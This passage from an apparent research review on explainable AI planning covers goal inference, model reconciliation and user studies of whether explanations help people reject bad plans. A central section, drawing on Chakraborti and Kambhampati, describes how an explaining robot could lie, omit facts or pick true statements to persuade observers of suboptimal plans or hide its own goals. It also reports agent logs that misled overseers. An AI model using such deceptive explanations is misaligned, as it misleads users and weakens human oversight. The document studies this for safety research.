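The system calculates each goal's probability by adding up the weights of the guesses that share that goal. In a maze with doors, keys and three gems, this method searched about 2,100 states. A standard method that works out what to do for every possible goal in advance searched 250,000 states and still rated all three gems equally likely.

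Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the method with human judgement. Eight people watched ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed attempts, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the search-budget model's and at 0.51 with those of a noisy-action model, which assumes randomness in the player's actions. In one recording, the player turns back to fetch a key. The noisy-action model treats this as a slip and still favours the wrong gem, while the search-budget model can treat it as the start of a better plan.

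This pilot study had only eight people and tested how people interpret somebody else's behaviour. A more direct test of the planning model used the moves of five other people, who completed 30 attempts each. Three-quarters of the way through an attempt, the method's top-ranked goal was correct 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word puzzle with five possible goals.

The method infers goals and plans but not false beliefs. A natural extension, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test, would treat the mental model m and the search settings k as further unknowns:

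P(g, m, k | choices) ∝ P(g) P(m) P(k) Π P(choice | g, m, k).

This is the earlier Bayesian update with more explanations, and their number grows quickly. If the observer may be right or wrong about each of seven roads, there are 128 possible mental models. Combining these with three goals and three levels of search gives 1,152 possibilities.

### When one number covers several causes

Many systems use the simpler noisy-choice model, where a single parameter β sets how strongly cost affects a choice. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) uses this model as one way to represent both how well the observer expects the robot to plan and the limits of her own thinking. A low β could therefore mean that she considers the robot careless, or that she can't tell a route costing 8 from one costing 10. In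 the first case she might need evidence that the planner is reliable, and in the second a comparison of the routes.

In their account, the observer can also conclude that she does not know the robot's model at all. Under this extra hypothesis, every behaviour is equally likely. Suppose the one-step observer initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and otherwise applies the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 to the roads out of S. A move to B has a probability of about 0.05 under the formula and one-third under the extra hypothesis. When the robot drives to B, the probability that she doesn't know its model rises from 0.1 to 0.44. Her mental model is completely correct, but she has begun to doubt it, and a system that measured only her surprise could easily make the same mistake.

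### Learning what puzzles people

Some researchers train a system to predict people's reactions to a plan directly, without working out what causes them. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) have people label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting or storing, and leave it blank if it makes no sense to them. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical sequence model learns to predict the labels, and the planner then looks for plans that score well.

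Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. Thirteen people found 97.3% of the actions in its plans explicable, compared with 77.8% for plans that only minimised effort. The heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift but looked the same as the light ones, so missing information probably caused the confusion. We infer this from the design of the experiment rather than from the labels, because people who knew the weights but did not think through their consequences could have left the same actions unlabelled.

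Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start from an explicit mental model instead. They built one for a simulated self-driving car from drivers' answers to eight questions about how such a car should behave, leaving out two on which opinions were divided. They assumed that people expect a plan that is optimal in that model. They then measured three distances between the car's plan and the nearest expected one, based on the plans' actions, the states they pass through, and how each action makes the next one possible. Using 159 plan ratings from 20 people, they fitted a regression that relates these distances to the share of actions that people find explicable.

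On each of 13 new driving problems, ten people gave the plans chosen this way a higher average score than the lowest-cost plans. The method clearly predicts something useful about people. But the expected plans are optimal by definition, so limited planning can affect the prediction only through the regression, where its effect is mixed with that of any errors in the mental model.

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, name both causes at the outset but then learn a single function, L(step, messages), which is 1 if a person who has received those messages would find a step explicable and 0 if not. The system chooses the set of messages that minimises

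cost of the messages + α × Σ(1 − L(step, messages)),

so α sets how much each puzzling step counts.

In the study, people watched a warehouse robot take a fragile box to an inspection station before delivering it, and they received another message about the task after each run. The researchers recruited 45 people and excluded seven who found nothing odd in the first run. This may have removed people who did not notice that the detour made the trip longer. A simple decision tree predicted the others' labels with an average cross-validation score of 0.935, but the paper does not report how many steps people found odd. If only a few were, a program that always predicted "explicable" would have scored well too.

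The tree predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station 1" would be enough to explain the detour, because people could guess that the box was fragile. A minimal explanation in the formal sense also has to state that the box is fragile. People sometimes infer more from a message than the formal method accounts for, and a model learned from people can capture these inferences.

The disadvantage appears when a system has to help people with different problems. Suppose that half the observers on the route map are misinformed and half look one step ahead. After hearing that A-G costs 9, only the misinformed half find the move to B sensible. A model trained on the whole group can predict that the message works half the time, but not for whom. If all the available messages are facts about the task, the system may also have none that helps the one-step observers. Sreedharan and colleagues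 acknowledge that people with a correct model may need help seeing long-term consequences, and that it is unclear how to automatically generate messages that provide this help.

The cause also affects what will puzzle the observer next. Once the misinformed observer learns the cost of A-G, she will use the right cost for every route that includes that road, but the one-step observer will make the same mistake on the next map where a low-cost first road leads to high-cost ones. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups, learning a separate model for each group, and using a new user's labels to assign her to one. This could distinguish the two causes, but only if the groups happened to correspond to them.

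### Being unsure what the observer believes

Other methods still use a mental model but don't assume the system knows it exactly. Some consider a set of possible mental models. Sreedharan and colleagues note as a drawback that the system must either ask many questions to find the right model or give enough information to cover them all.

*PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) needs only a list of terms that the person knows, plus any beliefs the system is confident she holds. The system removes unfamiliar terms by combining statements. For example, suppose it is raining, rain floods the ford, and a flooded ford closes the road. If she has never heard of the ford, the system can combine the last two statements and tell her that it is raining and that rain closes the road, which does one step of reasoning for her.

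The method also limits the number of statements, which is the closest it comes to representing her mental capacity. But it counts an explanation as successful if the claim follows logically from her updated beliefs, however hard the claim is to derive. By this standard, a passenger who knows all 55 distances among the depot and the van's ten stops needs no explanation of why the van's order is the shortest.

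Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the method on 120 people, who read explanations of why a robot had sent them data. The researchers replaced some words with Greek letters and told participants what one, two or three of the letters meant. People who knew one or two letters rated an explanation that used only those letters significantly higher than the standard version on all seven questions about understanding and satisfaction. Among people who knew three letters, only three of the seven differences were significant. Participants rated their own understanding and did not have to work out or check a plan.

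Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, attach a weight to each statement the person may believe. The probability of a possible state of the world ω is then

P(ω) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the statements that are true in ω).

If "A-G costs less than 7" is the only statement and has a weight of 2, its probability is e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. A good explanation makes the claim more probable while conflicting as little as possible with what the person probably believes.

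The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the states in which it is true. A conclusion that follows from beliefs held with certainty therefore has probability 1, even if deriving it takes a thousand steps. This definition can represent doubt about what a person believes, but not about whether she can work out what follows from her beliefs.

### When the goal is wrong

An observer may also misunderstand what the robot is trying to do. If she thinks it wants to use as few roads as possible, telling her the cost of A-G won't help. This false belief calls for a different correction and can look just like limited planning:

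| Observer | Original map | S-A closed, S-D = 3, D-G = 9 | Same, but S-D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks A-G costs 5 | A | B | B |
| Looks one step ahead | A | D | B |
| Thinks the robot wants the fewest roads | A or D | D | D |

The map that separated the misinformed observer from the one-step observer does not separate the one-step observer from an observer who is mistaken about the goal. The system needs both altered maps to tell all three apart.

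The person may also have set the goal herself and chosen the wrong one. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies people who specify a reward with certain behaviour in mind. Suppose a dispatcher wants the robot to pass a guard at A. She thinks the cheapest route to G goes through A, so she asks only for the cheapest route. The robot takes S-B-C-G, which is the cheapest route but misses the guard. The robot could accurately explain that its route is the cheapest, but she would still need to change her instruction to get the behaviour she wants.

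The system cannot observe her expectations, so Mechergui and Sreedharan propose to infer them from the reward she specified. This requires a model of how she predicts behaviour. If the system assumes that she knows the true costs and plans optimally, it will conclude that she expected S-B-C-G and that nothing is wrong. If it assumes either that she thinks A-G costs 5 or that she looks only one step ahead, it will correctly infer that she expected the robot to go to A. The system can therefore detect the problem without knowing its cause, and ask her whether passing A matters.

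Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a psychologically plausible model of her planning, such as noisy choice, could make these estimates more accurate. On the route map with the true costs and β = 1, noisy choice gives a probability of only 0.11 that she expected S-A-G. The system would not rule out that route, but it would still assign a much higher probability to her having expected the robot's actual route.

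### Testing on simulated observers

Researchers can use simulated observers to test whether a system can tell a mistaken belief from limited planning. They choose what each observer believes and how she plans, so they already know the right answer. But the simulations used to test learned reactions have mostly varied beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues gave each simulated user random values for three details of the task and had her plan optimally. Zhang and colleagues used a program that labelled an action inexplicable if it did not shorten the remaining plan found by a planner. Neither test included an observer with correct beliefs who had not searched far enough.

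The search-budget model could supply such observers, but a system may then depend on the exact settings of the simulation. In the maze, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified the right goal 73% of the time when it assumed the correct search settings. When the simulated players gave up sooner than it assumed, with q = 0.8 instead of 0.95, its accuracy fell to 53%.

A language model could simulate a more varied observer who asks questions in ordinary words. Zhou and colleagues built a simulated listener that uses a language model to interpret directions, but its judgments about which directions were helpful sometimes differed from people's. Even if a simulation produced the same questions as people, it could do so for different reasons. A stricter test would first use separate tasks to measure what real participants believe and how far ahead they plan. It would then check whether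 the simulation responds as they do, both when given a missing fact and when given a finished comparison of routes.

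## Can an explanation satisfy an observer and still mislead?

Model reconciliation allows only corrections that bring the observer's mental model closer to the system's own. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati show that the same search can produce false explanations without that rule.

### When corrections need not be true

Suppose an observer of the route map believes that A-G costs 5 and S-D costs 3, but has the other five costs right. She thinks S-A-G costs 6 and S-D-G costs 7. The robot's route costs 8, so the robot has to correct both mistakes before its route looks best to her. A single falsehood would also work. If the robot says that S-B costs 1 (actually 4), its route seems to cost 5, and the false explanation is half as long as the true one.

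Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguish a lie of omission, in which the system denies part of its model, from a lie of commission, in which it makes something up. In their example, a supervisor asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and wonders why it avoids the direct path. The true explanation is that rubble blocks the way in two places. The robot could instead say that there is no door to the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either lie is a single statement that rules out every route she might have preferred.

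Searching for lies can take more work than searching for true corrections. If the two models differ in d statements, there are at most 2ᵈ sets of true corrections. A search for lies isn't limited to these differences, so the number of candidate models grows as 2 to the power of the total number of statements in both models. This is weak protection against deception, though, because finding a simple lie such as "the road is closed" doesn't require an exhaustive search.

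The system can also drop the requirement that its plan really is optimal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the result a persuasion process. Suppose a navigation program proposes S-D-G, which costs 10, to someone who has every cost right, and falsely tells her that the road from B to C is closed. S-D-G then ties with S-A-G for the lowest cost in her model, so the false claim passes the test for a successful explanation.

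Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that designers would have to program such lies deliberately. But a system can also pass on a falsehood that it has recorded as true. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of explanation that separates what is true from what the agent knows and allows the agent to have false beliefs. In that account, reconciliation can also mean that the user corrects the agent.

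### Do people mind?

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) surveyed people about deception in an imaginary search of an earthquake-damaged building. According to an earlier version, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), 147 people were paid $1 each to take part. Of these, 49 considered deceiving a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that deceived a human, and 48 considered deceiving a robot. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they agreed with statements that the behaviour was fine.

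People were split roughly in half on whether it was acceptable to falsely report an area as clear to steer a teammate elsewhere, whoever the teammate was. They were more willing to accept a false explanation that was shorter than the true one, and about 60% approved of giving one to a robot. When the question added that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

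Participants also considered a true but high-level explanation, that two parts of the building did not connect. The explainer had not used this fact in planning, but only 15% of the first group objected. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when a robot received it. This suggests that people mind a simplified explanation much less than a false one, even if the simplified one does not describe how the planner reached its decision.

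Participants in the survey reacted to a story, and the questions presented the benefit of each deception as a fact. They did not have to decide whether to trust the same teammate again. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with doctors' white lies, which have considerably less support than they once did. In their other paper, they argue that designers should either avoid deception or get users' consent to it in advance. QUT, an Australian university, describes a later 498-person survey led by Andres Rosero, in which respondents recognised all three kinds of robot lie as deceptive but approved of only some.

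### How true statements can mislead

A system can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Take the observer with three false beliefs, who thinks that A-G costs 5, S-D costs 3 and D-G costs 20:

| Route proposed | Message | True? | Her costs for the routes through A, D and B | Is the route really the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-B-C-G | "A-G costs 9" | Yes | 10, 23, 8 | Yes |
| S-B-C-G | "The road from S to A is closed" | No | None, 23, 8 | Yes |
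| S-D-G | "A-G costs 9 and D-G costs 4" | Yes | 10, 7, 8 | No |

The first message is true and persuades her of something true, but she still has the wrong costs for both roads on the route through D. If she later needs to get from D to G, she will expect the trip to cost 20 and may cancel it, when it actually costs 4. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that ordinary minimal explanations already make omissions like this, and that people will base later decisions on the partly false model that remains.

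The third message is also true, but it persuades her that S-D-G is the best route, even though it costs 2 more than the robot's. She is misled because the program leaves out the real cost of S-D. Standard model reconciliation rules this out, since the plan has to be optimal in the system's own model. The method that balances explanations against plan costs allows it, because the plan only has to work in that model.

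The robot could even mislead her without sending a message. If it takes S-A-G, as she expects, she will think the trip cost 6 when it cost 10. In the swimming pool example, the robot takes the expected route because it secretly wants to relax by the pool, and the supervisor has no reason to ask about it.

Unlike the selective messages, a simplification labelled as such lets the observer know that the robot has left something out, so she can ask about it. For example, the robot could say, "Leaving out the rest of the map, the last road through A costs 9, which is more than my whole route."

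### What soundness does not cover

Sreedharan and colleagues require simplifications to be sound, so that any limit that holds in the simpler model also holds in the original. This rules out an important kind of false explanation, but at least three gaps follow from the definition.

Soundness depends on how the simplified model relates to the system's model, not to the world. If the system's model wrongly shows the road from B to C as closed, a sound simplification can support the false claim that no route costs less than 10.

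Second, a true limit may not answer the question that matters. If the navigation program proposes S-D-G and the observer asks "Why not through A?", a sound simplification can show that no route through A costs less than 10 without mentioning S-B-C-G.

Third, soundness guarantees that conclusions about what cannot be done are correct, but not conclusions about what would fix the problem. Suppose the robot chef has no whisk and a broken oven. A simplified model that includes only the missing whisk is enough to prove that the robot cannot bake a cake. If the user then buys a whisk, she could reasonably expect success, because the task is now possible in the simplified model, but the robot still cannot bake a cake. If the model had been labeled "simplified", she would have known that something was missing, but not that it was the oven.

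### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Researchers have to show people both good and bad plans to test whether they can tell the difference. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them (p = 0.02).

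Each explanation also said whether the plan was correct, so this result may not show that explanations themselves help people reject bad plans. Participants saw this verdict before deciding when they had explanations, but only afterward when they did not. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and a planner that wrongly classifies a bad plan as good could not give the same warning. When participants could instead ask the model to revise its plan, they judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly. Their average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in trust was statistically significant.

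In a larger study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. People who took part in planning and execution could repair faulty plans and mistakes, but their trust did not match the results any better. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. Taking part also required considerable mental effort, and in some tasks it made the plans worse. The study tested involvement rather than explanations, but it shows that seeing every step of a plan may not be enough to judge it.

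Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent's record of its actions. In their final experiment, 12 people used a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent with the new display. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small, but the rise in confidence is worrying.

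Researchers have also tested explanations of single answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 people science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The last column below follows from the published accuracy figures:

| Shown with the answer | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
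|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| Model's reasoning | 60% | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 68% | 47% |

People who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Only the group that saw both sides accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is promising but weak. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance, and the two-sided group's overall accuracy was no higher than that of the group that saw the model's reasoning.

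*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for AI advice that was not about plans. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (odds ratio 1.26, p = 0.007). People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a non-significant difference. A score combining both rates would show an improvement, even though people were no better at catching mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning they read was flawed.

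People's ratings are a poor substitute for testing what they understand. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out what an agent trained by trial and error was trying to achieve. They were right only 34.9% of the time on average, and the type of explanation that led to the second most accurate answers received the lowest ratings. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans. People's preferences predicted which of two plans was more helpful less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The plans were meant to be correct, so the study tested how useful they were, not whether people could reject bad advice.

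Explanations can, however, help people use good advice. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations improved people's performance in a task where an algorithm helped them find good settings, without adding to their mental effort. Of the participants who succeeded, 44.3% had tried values outside the range the explanation gave them, so many were not simply following it. In the treasure hunt by Zhou and colleagues, the directions that people rated more helpful also led to shorter paths. Neither result shows that explanations help people reject bad advice.

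### Can people check for themselves?

If an observer can check an explanation, she doesn't have to rely on the system's honesty. When the robot tells her that A-G costs 9, she could look for a road sign, and when it says that its route costs 8, she can add up the three roads. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that the participants in their study could not verify, so the results may be too pessimistic for situations in which people can check what they are told.

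But checking also takes ability. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering a pizza and side dishes read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket. The browser showed only two, but the participant believed the log.

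Even someone who spots bad advice needs to know what to do instead. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes navigation experiments in which wrong suggestions pointed in the opposite direction from the correct one. The researchers told participants this in advance, so anyone who recognised a wrong suggestion could usually work out the right turn. Someone who rejects a ten-stop delivery plan has no such clue to a better order.

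Checking takes time, too. Suppose one proposed route in ten is 2 units worse than the best route, and the observer catches half of these by checking. Checking every route saves her 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 units per trip on average, so it is worthwhile only if the time and effort of each check amount to less than that. If a bad route were 200 units worse, checking would save her 10 units per trip, and she could justify much more effort.

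A system could make checking easier by giving the best argument against its own plan, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. For S-D-G, that argument would be "S-B-C-G may cost less." An observer who had considered only routes with two roads would then have a specific alternative to check, and could see with a few additions that it costs 8. But the system can offer this argument only if its planner has found the better route, and a system designed to persuade her could leave the argument out.
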